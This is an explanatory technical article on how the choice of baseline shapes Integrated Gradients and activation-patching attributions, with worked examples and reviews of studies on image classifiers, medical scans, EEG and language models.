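# Baselines in Integrated Gradients, and whether aligned baselines make attribution methods comparable

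## What Integrated Gradients and activation patching measure

Integrated Gradients (IG) and activation patching are two methods for finding out which parts of a neural network, or of its input, account for a particular output. A neural network is a function that uses many layers of simple arithmetic to turn input numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph or the vectors that represent the words of a sentence, into output numbers, such as a score for the label "goldfinch" or for the next word "Paris". The function is far too large to understand by reading it. To explain a high goldfinch score, a researcher therefore tries to divide the credit by giving each pixel or internal component an attribution score. A large positive score means the part raised the output, a large negative score means it lowered the output, and a score near zero means it made little difference.

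The effect of any part of an input or network can only be measured relative to what could have been there instead. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, defines every score relative to a second input, the baseline, which represents the absence of whatever the real input contains. The paper notes that people assign blame in much the same way, because they call something a cause by considering what would have happened without it. Activation patching doesn't use the term "baseline", but it replaces one internal value with another, and the replacement value serves as the baseline.

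### Why a plain gradient misleads

The attribution score that takes the least compute comes from the gradient. The gradient of the output with respect to a feature is the rate at which the output changes as that feature changes and the others stay fixed. In a linear model, where the output is a weighted sum of the features, the gradient is the feature's weight, and multiplying it by the feature's value gives the feature's exact contribution. Deep networks are not linear, so the gradient at one point can be a poor guide to how much a feature contributed to the output.

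Sundararajan and colleagues give a one-feature example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x). ReLU, a standard building block of networks, returns its argument if that is positive and zero otherwise. The output rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and stays at 1 for larger x. Suppose the input is 2 and the baseline is 0. Because x is the only feature, it accounts for the whole rise in output from 0 to 1. But the slope at x = 2 is zero, so any score computed from it is also zero.

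This levelling-off, or saturation, is common in real networks. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* (2020) plots the output of Inception V4, an image classifier, as a picture fades in from its baseline. The score for the correct class rises early and then flattens, so the gradient at the real image is measured where the score hardly changes.

*How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) warns that slope times value can also overshoot. For example, if a unit computes max(x − 1, 0) and x is 1.1, the output is 0.1 but the slope is 1, so slope times value is 1.1, eleven times the output.

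### The formula and its sum

IG replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along the whole way from baseline to input. For feature i:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ [∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ] dα

Here x is the actual input, x′ is the baseline, and α is a number that runs from 0 to 1. The expression x′ + α(x − x′) blends the two, giving the baseline at α = 0 and the actual input at α = 1. As α increases, all the features move together along a straight line. The fraction inside the integral is the slope of the output with respect to feature i at the blend, and the integral averages that slope over the line. The factor in front is the difference between feature i's actual and baseline values, so a feature whose two values are equal always scores zero. In the saturated example, the slope is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the second, so the average is ½. The difference is 2,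 so the score is ½ × 2 = 1, as it should be.

The factor in front may look like an arbitrary weighting. It comes from the chain rule. As α increases, each feature i moves at the rate xᵢ − x′ᵢ, and the output changes at the combined rate

df/dα = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f/∂xᵢ

Now integrate both sides from α = 0 to α = 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the total change in the output. On the right stand the IG scores, added together. Hence

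Σᵢ IGᵢ(x) = f(x) − f(x′)

This property, called completeness, holds for any baseline, provided that f is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere, which is true of networks built from the usual parts. For example, let f be the product x₁x₂, with baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 3). The slope with respect to x₁ is x₂, which averages 1.5 along the line, and multiplying by the distance of 2 gives a score of 3. The slope with respect to x₂ is x₁, which averages 1, and multiplying by the distance of 3 also gives 3. The two scores add up to 6, the full change in the output.

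The scores divide up the change from the baseline, so one can read them as shares of the output only when f(x′) is close to zero. Not everyone thinks completeness is worth having. Sundararajan and colleagues value it most where the output is used as a quantity, as in a model that sets insurance premiums. In the comments on Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a 2024 post that defends IG, one commenter doubts that any sensible method could have this property, and another replies that scores with no fixed total hardly count as attributions.

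### Computing the average

Nobody can work out the integral exactly for a large network, so in practice one takes the slope at m evenly spaced points along the line and averages:

IGᵢ(x) ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × (1/m) × Σₖ ∂f(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ, for k = 1 to m

Completeness means that the exact scores add up to f(x) − f(x′), so a large gap between that difference and the sum of the approximate scores is a reason to increase m. Ten steps in the saturated example put only four points on the rising part (software usually takes the slope at the kink to be zero), so the score is 0.8 instead of 1. With a hundred steps it is 0.98. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5 per cent of f(x) − f(x′), though they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation network because it was strongly nonlinear. How large a gap is acceptable is a matter of judgement; *Visualizing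 the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* suggests comparing it with the size of the output.

The test checks only the arithmetic. It can miss errors in individual scores that cancel in the total, and it can't detect a poorly chosen baseline.

### From cost sharing to hidden layers

Integrated Gradients uses a rule from game theory for dividing the cost of a joint project among participants with different demands. Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley published the theory behind the rule in 1974. The rule raises all the demands from zero in proportion and charges each participant for the cost that its own increments add. The cost corresponds to the function, the demands to the features, and zero demand to the baseline. *Paths and consistency in additive cost sharing* (Friedman, 2004) gives a direct proof that all additive cost-sharing methods are sums of "path methods", which do the same accounting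 along a route from zero to the actual demands. The Aumann–Shapley route is the straight line. Sundararajan and colleagues applied it to neural networks and argued that no other single path always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and values.

The features in the IG formula can also be the activations of a hidden layer (the numbers that its units produce), with f as the part of the network downstream of that layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues used the chain rule to split each input's IG score among the hidden units that carry the input's effect. They called a unit's share its conductance, and the conductances in any one layer also add up to f(x) − f(x′). Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) then showed in *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance* that a unit's total conductance equals path IG computed directly on the hidden layer, which made it much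 easier to program. Apollo Research uses IG to measure how strongly a feature in one layer drives a feature in the next. In these uses, IG scores internal components, as activation patching does.

### Activation patching

IG averages slopes, while activation patching changes an activation as the model runs and measures the effect on the output. The activation usually comes from an attention head, which moves information between the words of a text, or an MLP layer, which processes each position separately. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) illustrates the procedure with two prompts. The clean prompt is "The Eiffel Tower is in", which the model should complete with "Paris". The counterfactual prompt (most of the literature says "corrupted") is "The Colosseum is in", whose answer is "Rome".

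1. Run the model on the clean prompt and save the activations of the components of interest.
2. Run it on the counterfactual prompt and record the output.
3. Run it on the counterfactual prompt again, but overwrite one component's activation with the value saved from the clean run. Everything downstream then recomputes from the altered value.
4. Compare the output with that of step 2, and repeat for the next component.

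If "Paris" comes back in step 3, the activation was enough to restore the clean answer. This direction, from clean into counterfactual, is denoising. Noising goes the other way: one runs the clean prompt, overwrites one component with its counterfactual value, and looks for damage. In the notation of Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, the noising effect of a component n is

I(n) = L(clean run with n set to its counterfactual value) − L(clean run)

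where L is the output metric. A component that supports the clean answer gets a negative number here and a positive one from IG, so anyone who sets the two side by side has to flip a sign first.

Noising and denoising the same activation can lead to different conclusions, as *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) shows with two toy circuits. In the first, a component C fires only if both A and B carry the clean signal. Noising A alone breaks the behaviour, but denoising A alone does not restore it, because B is still corrupted. In the second, C needs only one of the two, so denoising A alone restores the behaviour, and noising A alone does not break it, because B still carries the clean signal. Noising therefore tests whether an activation is necessary and denoising tests whether it is sufficient, in both cases with every other component left in the state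 of the run being patched. A late component can also look sufficient by itself only because its saved clean value already includes the results of earlier components.

The output metric L and the f in the IG formula must each be a single number. Language models produce a raw score, or logit, for every possible next word, and then convert the logits into probabilities. The metric can be the logit of "Paris", its probability, or the difference between the logits of "Paris" and "Rome". Heimersheim and Nanda prefer the difference. It is unaffected by anything that raises both logits equally, and it changes roughly in proportion to what each component adds. By contrast, raising one logit by 2 can raise its probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on where it started. Zhang and Nanda rescale the difference so that 0 corresponds to the counterfactual run's performance and 1 to the clean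 run's.

The rescaled figure can show partial recovery when a patch has only broken the model. If the logit difference is −3 in the counterfactual run and +3 in the clean run, a patch that leaves the two logits equal will register as 50 per cent recovery. Nanda describes this problem in *Attribution Patching*.

### Attribution patching, the first-order estimate

Activation patching needs a fresh run of the model for every component. On a prompt of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words), Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion separate neuron activations in Chinchilla 70B, a language model from 2022. Nanda's remedy was to estimate the effect of a patch from the gradient:

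estimated effect = (new activation − current activation) × slope of L at the current activation

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which assumes the output keeps its current slope as a component's value changes. One backward pass, the procedure that computes gradients during training, gives the slopes for all components, so two forward runs and one backward pass are enough to estimate the effect of every patch. For the attention heads of GPT-2 XL on a 100-token prompt, Nanda estimates that this reduces computation about 30,000-fold. In *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023) apply the same estimate to the connections between components and call it edge attribution patching (EAP).

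Saturation can again make the gradient-based estimate inaccurate. Take f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) again, where x is an activation with clean value 2 and counterfactual value 0. Noising x changes the output by −1, but the estimated change is −2 times the slope at 2, which is 0. Denoising x changes the output by +1, but the estimated change is 2 times the slope at 0, which is 2. IG between the same two values gives exactly 1. Completeness guarantees that IG and patching agree in size when only one component changes, but not when several change together.

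Syed and colleagues note that attribution patching returns zero for everything if L is the KL divergence from the clean output (a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another), because the clean run is at the minimum of L, where every slope is zero. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) avoids this by averaging the slopes over blends of the clean and counterfactual inputs. This method, called EAP-IG, applies IG to connections. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* (2026) uses it to find the connections behind a language model's behaviour before editing what the model has stored.

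### Compared with what?

Integrated Gradients (IG) and activation patching both compare a model's behavior with a reference, so changing the reference changes what they measure. Heimersheim and Nanda use different reference prompts for "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" identifies the components that process the landmark. Patching from an Italian version of the same sentence identifies those that register the language, but may entirely miss the recall of the fact, since both prompts require it. Replacing an activation with zero or its average over a dataset also compares the model with a reference state, but one that may never occur in an actual run. IG with a black baseline compares a photograph with a black image, so each pixel's score reflects its departure from black.

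A formula can also leave the reference implicit. Syed and colleagues compute the EAP score from the difference between the counterfactual and the clean activation. *Addressing the Reasoning Gap* writes the plain EAP score as activation times gradient, with no subtraction, which amounts to a comparison with zero. Two tables of "EAP scores" for the same model and prompts could therefore differ simply because they use different references.

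## How the baseline changes the scores

The baseline x′ appears in two places in the IG formula. It sets the multiplier xᵢ − x′ᵢ, the difference between a feature's actual value and its baseline value, and the starting point of the straight line along which IG integrates the gradients. It also determines the sum of the scores, which by completeness equals f(x) − f(x′). Changing the baseline can therefore change the scores even when the model and the input stay the same.

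### The multiplier and the total

In a linear model the slopes are the same everywhere, so it makes no difference where the line starts, and one can see the multiplier at work by itself. Take f = 2x₁ + x₂ at the input (1, 3), where the output is 5:

| Baseline | Distances (x₁, x₂) | Scores (x₁, x₂) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1, 3 | 2, 3 | 5 |
| (0, 3) | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | −1, 1 | −2, 1 | −1 |

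With the first baseline, x₂ ranks above x₁, and with the second, x₂ gets a score of zero. With the third, x₁ gets a negative score although its weight in the model is +2, because x₁ is lower in the input than in the baseline. A negative IG score can mean that increasing the feature would lower the output, or that the feature raises the output but the input has less of it than the baseline, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) shows the signs changing with the baseline on simulated images. A baseline on the classifier's decision boundary and within the range of the data gave only positive scores, while a random baseline gave both positive and negative scores.

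Programmers can easily change the baseline by accident. They often standardise a model's inputs by subtracting the average and dividing by the spread, which makes a baseline of zeros stand for the average input. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (Higgs, Jones and colleagues, 2026) discusses this for Lorenz-63, a chaotic system of three equations that weather researchers use as a toy model. Zero in the raw coordinates is a state that the system never visits, but after standardisation it is the average state.

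Differences between totals, which run from 5 to −1 in the table, are easiest to interpret when the output is a physical quantity. Higgs and colleagues describe a network that Mamalakis and colleagues studied in 2023, which predicts the global average temperature from a map of yearly temperatures. With a baseline of zero everywhere, the scores for 2022 add up to the whole predicted 15.4 °C and are spread over the tropics and subtropics. With the average map for 1850–1880 as the baseline, they add up to the warming since then, and land and mid-latitude oceans stand out. With the map for 2025, a slightly warmer year in the data, they add up to only −0.3 °C, and all of them are small.

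### The region where IG collects gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to check that the output at the baseline is close to zero. This settles the total, but there are many ways to divide a total. Take f = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1) at the input (1, 1), where the output is 1. The function stays at 0 until the two features add up to more than 1, and from there it rises with a slope of 1 in each feature. All three of these baselines have an output of exactly 0:

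| Baseline | Share of the line with slope 1 | Distances (x₁, x₂) | Scores (x₁, x₂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1/2 | 1, 1 | 1/2, 1/2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 2/3 | 0.5, 1 | 1/3, 2/3 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |

The distance for x₂ is 1 in every row, so its score doubles only because its average gradient doubles. A line that starts nearer the threshold spends less of its length on the flat part, which raises the average gradient. The average gradient for x₁ rises just as much, but its distance shrinks faster, so its score falls to 0. A near-zero baseline output therefore does not determine the individual scores. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a survey of attribution methods, gets the same two extreme results from the product x₁x₂ at (1, 1), where the baselines (0, 0) and (1, 0) also both have output 0. The survey treats both results as valid, each for its own comparison.

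For any two baselines b and c, one can separate the effect of the multiplier from the effect of the gradients exactly. Write ḡᵢ(b) for the average slope of feature i along the line from b to x. Then

IGᵢ(b) − IGᵢ(c) = (cᵢ − bᵢ) × ḡᵢ(b) + (xᵢ − cᵢ) × (ḡᵢ(b) − ḡᵢ(c))

The first term comes from the change in distance and the second from the change in average slope. In the example, moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0) reduces the score of x₁ from 1/2 to 1/3. The first term lowers the score by 1/3, and the second raises it by 1/6.

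Both terms shrink as the two baselines approach each other, provided that the model is smooth. Geiger, Wagner and colleagues (2025) use this in *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* to prove that the scores from an arbitrary baseline and those from an ideal one differ by at most C times the distance between the baselines. C depends on how steep the model is, how quickly its slopes change and how far the input lies from the ideal baseline. A slight adjustment to a baseline should therefore do little harm, but the baselines people choose between usually differ by much more. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, a black and a white image of 512 × 512 pixels are a distance of 512 apart, and the bound then allows almost any difference between the scores.

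Another problem in a trained network is that the line from the baseline to the input may pass through inputs unlike anything in the training data, where training did not directly constrain the gradients. These parts of the line can contribute much of the score. For Inception V4, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* shows that the large gradients come early, when the photograph has only begun to fade in from black, so the scores depend mostly on nearly black images.

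Interpolated inputs are even less realistic for language models, because a point halfway between two word vectors usually doesn't represent any word. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) tests a path that starts with every word vector set to zero and attributes the logit of a target word such as "liberal" or "conservative". It concludes that IG performs poorly on large language models because this path takes the model so far from its data that artefacts dominate the collected gradients.

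*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) avoids the zero vector by using a model trained to fill in hidden words. Its baseline is the mask token, the placeholder for a hidden word, which appears very often in training and which the model has learned to treat as a lack of information. Models that only predict the next word have no such placeholder, and for them both zero vectors and padding tokens (the filler that brings texts to equal length) are off-distribution. The paper describes every point on the line from the mask token to the actual word as a state from training. This seems too strong, because in masked training each position holds either the placeholder or a word, never a mixture of the two, so only the ends of the line occur in training.

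### Features that match the baseline

Because of the multiplier, a feature that matches its baseline value scores zero, however steep the slope. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* illustrates this with a model that predicts a patient's risk from health data and has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar is 0 and the baseline is all zeros, blood sugar gets no credit for the high predicted risk, even though a level of 0 would be fatal.

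The article demonstrates the same problem on photographs. Readers can choose any colour from a picture as the baseline, and pixels of that colour then drop out of the attribution map, even where they belong to the main object. With the usual black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale receive no attribution for the label "killer whale". A baseline of random noise only scatters the problem across the image, because some of its pixels will happen to be close in colour to the photograph's.

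Inputs that nearly match the baseline also get low scores. The path of the Lorenz-63 system circles around two lobes, and between them a tiny change can decide which lobe it enters next. Higgs and colleagues trained a small network to forecast the system and found, as expected, that the plain gradient is largest in this region. But IG with the average state as its baseline gives all three variables little importance there, because two of them are close to their averages.

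Activation patching has the same problem. If a component has the same activation in the clean and counterfactual runs, replacing one with the other changes nothing, no matter how much the model relies on that component, as with the recall of the city in the English and Italian Colosseum sentences. The problem also arises in *LIG* (2026), which uses IG to measure how the tokens in one layer of a transformer, the architecture of most language models, contribute to each token's output. One of its baselines is the output token's own vector, which makes that token's contribution to itself zero by construction. The paper replaces this zero with an estimate, which is the token's score under a zero baseline multiplied by the ratio between the other tokens' summed scores under the two baselines.

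Giving zero scores to features that match the baseline may not be a fault, since the baseline is supposed to represent absence and a method shouldn't give credit to something that isn't there. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* concedes this, and notes that the inventors of IG were aware of the effect. The effect can also be useful. Anyone who doesn't want scores for the markers at the start and end of a text can leave them in the baseline, and they will score zero. The Lorenz result is defensible on similar grounds. Discussing gradient-times-input scores for standardised data, Higgs and colleagues say that a variable near its mean "rightly receives little attribution", since it does little to move the prediction away from the average one. The plain gradient is the better tool for finding which small changes could upset the forecast, because it measures sensitivity.

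The defence works only when the baseline value represents absence, both for the model and for the question at hand. A blood sugar reading of 0 is a measurement, not a missing one, and black is the colour of the whale's back. In medicine, the disease is sometimes itself a kind of absence. Geiger and colleagues give the example of oesophageal manometry, which records pressure along the gullet as a person swallows. In some patients the normal pressure wave is missing, so the recording shows low values. A baseline of zeros resembles the disease, so the multiplier is close to zero where a doctor would look. An X-ray of a collapsed lung can cause the same problem, because the sign of illness may be a missing lung boundary.

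They tested this on images in which the diseased region was outlined, and measured the share of the total attribution that fell outside the outline. For manometry, the share was 85 per cent with a baseline of zeros and 72 to 75 per cent with a generated healthy version of the same recording. A baseline of zeros gives no attribution to pixels whose value is zero, but this can't be the whole explanation. A baseline of all ones differs most from the dark diseased areas, so it should have lowered the share, but the share rose to 88 per cent, perhaps because this baseline also differs most from healthy dark areas. On brain scans, switching from zeros to ones raised the share much more, from 65 to 84 per cent. These figures measure only agreement with the outline. The classifier may be using evidence from elsewhere in the image, in which case a map that stays within the outline would be wrong.

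### How much the scores move in practice

Most published measurements show how the baseline changes a method's score on some test of quality. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) compared three baselines for plain IG on 500 photographs, using ResNet18, a small image classifier. The test, DiffID, gives a high score if the model's confidence rises quickly when the top-ranked pixels are added first and falls quickly when they are removed first. IG scored 0.156 with a baseline of zeros, 0.272 with the average colour and 0.304 with a blurred copy of the photograph.

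Replacing the zero baseline with a blurred copy nearly doubled IG's score and changed how IG compared with other methods. With zeros, plain IG scored less than half as much as the paper's proposed method (0.345). With the blurred copy, IG came within about 0.01 of that method (0.314). The gap with zeros therefore came largely from the baseline, but someone who read only that result would attribute it to the method.

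The effect also varies from model to model. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tested a range of baselines with a modified form of IG on two image models, the transformer EVA-02 and the older, convolutional ResNet101. Baselines of a single fixed colour gave almost the same results as black. Four of the six quality measures stayed within 0.7 per cent of their average on EVA-02 and within 4 per cent on ResNet101. The other two, which measure how well the map locates the object, stayed within 8.4 per cent on both models.

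Noise baselines affected the two models differently. Normally distributed noise cut the overlap between map and object by three quarters on EVA-02 but left it largely unchanged on ResNet101. Uniform noise reduced the overlap by 31 per cent on EVA-02 but produced the best overlap of any baseline on ResNet101. A baseline that works well on one model therefore needs to be checked again on the next. The fixed colours had very similar scores, but their maps were not necessarily the same, because each colour removes different pixels from a given photograph and these differences can average out over many photographs.

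Šarčević and Frid (2026) examined the scores themselves in *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*. They trained InceptionTime, a convolutional network for time series, to distinguish 70 people with major depression from 70 healthy controls. The input was two-second windows from a 19-channel electroencephalogram (EEG), a record of the brain's electrical activity from electrodes on the scalp. They divided the participants into five groups and trained five models, testing each on the group left out of its training. Average accuracy was 91 per cent.

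They then ran IG with 100 steps on 4,000 correctly classified test windows, once with a baseline of all zeros and once with Gaussian noise that had the mean and variance of the training data. To rank the 19 channels, they averaged the absolute scores over time, each person's windows and the five models. They compared rankings by Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones, and by the overlap among the top one, three and five channels. They report that tau was "consistently high" across the five models and conclude that the dominant patterns were reasonably stable.

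It is unclear how strong this evidence is. The tau values appear only in a chart, and the comparison is described differently in the methods and the results. The results are described as comparing "subject-specific local baselines" with a global zero signal, with no mention of noise, so readers can't be sure which two baselines the chart compares.

Even if the comparison was between zeros and noise, the set-up made agreement likely. Šarčević and Frid had standardised every channel, so zero was each channel's average value, and noise on the same scale would scatter around that average. The signal would typically be about √2 times as far from the noise as from zero, but this factor would be roughly the same in all 19 channels, so the multiplier would be unlikely to reorder them. Any difference between the rankings would have to come from the gradients, and averaging over thousands of windows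 smooths out much of that difference. Taking absolute values also hides every change of sign, which was the most striking effect of a new baseline in the linear example above.

The ranking also doesn't show when in a window the important signal occurs. The two researchers tried to read the scores moment by moment, but found the patterns too unstable across people and models to interpret. The stability they report is for whole channels only.

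## Choosing a baseline for the question being asked

Choosing a baseline means deciding what to compare the model's output with, so it requires knowing the question first. A doctor may want to know why a classifier labels a scan diseased rather than healthy. An engineer may want to know why one prompt leads to "Paris" when a similar one leads to "Rome". A baseline that suits one of these questions can be useless for the other.

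### Single reference images

The usual default is a black image, or all zeros for other kinds of data. With this baseline, IG explains why the model gives this output rather than the one it gives for a blank input. The baseline requires no computation and is the same for every input. "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks", which introduced IG, describes it as natural for object recognition, on the assumption that the model's prediction for a black image is neutral. It fails when zero is a meaningful value, as with the blood sugar reading and the black whale.

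The mean baseline sets each feature to its average over the training data, so the input is compared with an average case. This makes sense for features such as temperature or blood pressure, but an average of real cases may not resemble any real case. The average of a thousand photographs is a brownish blur, and if a table codes sex as 0 or 1, the average is about 0.5, a value no patient has.

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* describes several alternatives for images, including the "maximum distance" baseline, which moves every pixel to whichever end of the brightness range is farther from its actual value. This prevents any pixel from getting zero attribution simply because it matches the baseline. But dark pixels become white and light ones black, so the baseline is a crude negative that still contains much of the photograph's information, and it is hard to say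 what question one would answer by comparing the two.

A blurred copy removes detail and keeps the rough layout of colours, so it suits the question of which details the model needs. It also matches most people's idea of missing visual information. The drawback is that smooth areas get low scores, because averaging each pixel with its neighbours hardly changes them, while edges and fine texture get high scores.

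Choi, Duplessis and Belongie (2025), in *Unlearning-Based Neural Interpretations*, add that a blurred image may not represent missing information to a model. Developers often train classifiers on blurred or recoloured copies of their images to make them more robust, and such a model can be at least as confident about the blurred copy as about the original. The total that IG divides among the pixels is then close to zero or negative. Photographs that are already out of focus are also a problem, because blurring them again changes little. Choi and colleagues found that IG with a blurred baseline picked out no meaningful features in them.

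A random baseline draws each pixel independently from the whole brightness range. It suits the question of why the model responds as it does to this image rather than to a meaningless one, and it favours no particular colour or texture. However, each draw leaves a different speckle in the map. Another option is to make the baseline by adding Gaussian noise to the actual image. With a little noise the object stays visible, so the scores mostly reflect the model's sensitivity to small disturbances. The baseline approaches the uniformly random one when the noise is large and clipped to the valid range.

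### Averaging over many references

The obvious cure for speckle is to run IG from many baselines and average the scores. Expected Gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, does this for baselines drawn from a distribution D, usually the training data:

EGᵢ(x) = average over x′ from D and α from 0 to 1 of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ

In practice, each step draws one training example x′ and one position α on the line between x′ and x, computes the gradient there, and adds the result to a running average. The scores add up to f(x) minus the average output over D, so they help answer why the output for x differs from the model's typical output.

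The references are real examples, and few of them match the input at any given pixel, so no colour disappears from the map entirely. However, the method converges more slowly than ordinary IG. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* found that, with the same number of steps, the sum of the scores was further from its target than with ordinary IG, and it leaves open whether the benefit is worth the slower convergence.

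Averaging the scores over several references is different from averaging the references and running IG once. Take f(x) = x², with input 1 and references −1 and 1:

- From the reference −1, the score is f(1) − f(−1) = 0. From the reference 1, the input and the baseline coincide, so the score is again 0. The average score is 0.
- The average of the two references is 0. From there, the score is f(1) − f(0) = 1.

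The first calculation divides up f(x) minus the average of f(x′), and the second divides up f(x) minus f at the average x′. The two agree for linear models, but usually not for others. Here both references produce the same output as the input, so the first calculation has no difference in output to divide up. The second compares the input with a state that occurs in neither reference. When a paper says only that it used "a mean baseline", readers can't tell which calculation it used.

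An average near zero can also come from large scores of opposite sign that cancel out. If f(x) = x, the input is 0, and the references are again −1 and 1, the scores are +1 and −1. The spread of the scores across references is therefore worth reporting along with their average.

Expected Gradients also leaves open which population to use. The training data of a disease classifier may be half sick and half healthy because someone balanced it that way, and the "typical output" then reflects that decision. The method also blends the input with each reference, and a blend of two unrelated photographs is unrealistic even if both photographs are real. On the brain scans that Geiger and colleagues used, Expected Gradients put 75 per cent of the attribution outside the diseased region, while a baseline of zeros put 65 per cent there.

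### A healthy version of the same scan

Geiger and colleagues argue that a medical baseline should satisfy three conditions. It should give the classifier almost no evidence of the disease, look like a scan that could exist, and be close to the patient's own scan. A blank image meets only the first. A scan from a random healthy person meets the first two but differs from the patient's in anatomy. A counterfactual, which is a version of the patient's scan without the disease, meets all three. No such scan exists, so a generative model has to make it.

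They tried two ways of generating a healthy version of a scan. One uses a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses a scan into a short code and rebuilds scans from such codes. The program adjusts the code until the classifier labels the rebuilt scan healthy. The other uses a diffusion model, which adds noise to the scan and then removes it while steering towards the healthy class. The first approach uses the classifier under study, so it might find a change that alters the classifier's output but leaves the disease in place. The second avoids this circularity because it doesn't use that classifier.

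The benefit varied, and was largest in the earlier comparison on gullet-pressure recordings. On brain scans, the share of attribution outside the doctors' outline fell only from 65 per cent with zeros to between 60 and 62 per cent with counterfactuals. On chest X-rays, the counterfactuals scored 85 to 88 per cent, about the same as a simple blur at 87. References sampled from healthy patients did not work as well as a patient-specific baseline. On brain scans, Expected Gradients with 50 healthy references put 74 per cent of attribution outside the outline, and the average healthy scan put 83 per cent there.

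IG can give credit only where the baseline differs from the scan, but those differences alone do not isolate the outlined region. When Geiger and colleagues used the raw difference between scan and counterfactual as the map, 87 to 97 per cent of it fell outside the outline. The generator evidently alters the whole image slightly, and the gradients remove most of the irrelevant changes.

The method can hide a classifier's faults from an auditor. Suppose a hospital stamps a mark in the corner of its X-rays and the classifier has learned to associate the mark with disease. A generator trained to remove disease may leave the mark in the baseline, and the mark then scores zero. The resulting map looks medically sensible, and the auditor would need a baseline without the mark to find the fault. Generating a counterfactual for every scan also takes more computation, which Geiger and colleagues name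 as the main limitation.

### Unlearning the input

Choi and colleagues object to all fixed recipes for baselines because using one means assuming that certain features are unimportant, such as dark features with a black baseline or smooth features with a blurred one. Their method, UNI, derives a baseline from the model in three steps.

1. Change the model's weights by one step in the direction that most increases its error on this image. The altered model has partly "unlearned" the image and is less confident about it.
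2. Return to the original model and look for a small change to the image that makes its predictions match those of the altered model. The search takes ten steps and holds the change to a fixed size.
3. Use the changed image as the baseline for ordinary IG.

Step 2 matches the predictions for all classes because an image can reach the right confidence for one class for reasons unrelated to the features in question. Choi and colleagues want the model's confidence to rise steadily from the baseline to the input, and they measured this by the rank correlation between confidence and position on the line. Across six image classifiers, the correlation was 0.89 to 0.99 for UNI and 0.28 to 0.88 for standard IG. The improvement is real, but UNI's search for a baseline is designed to lower the confidence while staying close to the input, which makes a steady rise likely.

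They also tested whether an attacker could change the map by altering the image slightly without changing the predicted label. The maps before and after the attack correlated only weakly for UNI, at about 0.3, but IG did worse on every model, with correlations between 0.01 and 0.14. Two of the six models have identical results for every method in both tables of this experiment, probably because of a copying error, so the evidence covers five models at most.

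Calling a UNI baseline "featureless" is harder to accept. The model's confidence in the right class fell by 70 to 95 per cent between the image and the baseline, yet the two looked nearly the same, with an average distance of at most 0.025 on LPIPS, a measure of visual difference on which identical images score 0. A change that leaves a boat looking like a boat but sharply lowers the classifier's confidence in that class is close to what security researchers call an adversarial example. UNI scores therefore show which small changes to the image would undermine the prediction. That is useful to know about a fragile model, but it doesn't identify the parts of the picture that show the boat. The limit on the size of the change is also an assumption from outside the model, although Choi and colleagues say the method eliminates all such assumptions.

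An appendix to the UNI paper extends the method to language models and compares attribution patching with activation patching on 100 prompts. The two sets of scores were about half as far apart with a UNI baseline as with a random one (3.12 versus 6.64 on Pythia-1b, for example). But a baseline closer to the input gives smaller effects and smaller errors regardless of its other merits, and these distances aren't scaled to the size of the effects. The UNI baseline was so close to the input that converting each of its vectors to the nearest word gave back the original prompt.

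### References with a chosen output

In *A Canonical Background Distribution for Shapley Attribution*, Hentschel (2026) starts instead from the model's output and takes the question to be why the model gives f(x) rather than its average prediction f₀. The paper concerns Shapley values, which average the effect of switching a feature from its reference value to its actual value over every possible order of switching the features. Hentschel has also applied the same principle to IG.

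Hentschel computes the model's prediction for every training example and uses as references a fixed number of examples whose predictions are closest to f₀. If their average prediction is slightly too high or too low, the program shifts the selection up or down the list of predictions until the average is as near to f₀ as possible. The scores then add up to f(x) − f₀, apart from a small error that one can report. The average input would not work as a reference, because in a nonlinear model its output generally differs from f₀. For example, the average of −1 and 1 is 0, whose square is 0, but the average of their squares is 1. For a classifier with many classes, the procedure uses all the logits at once, after subtracting their average, so that every class has the same references.

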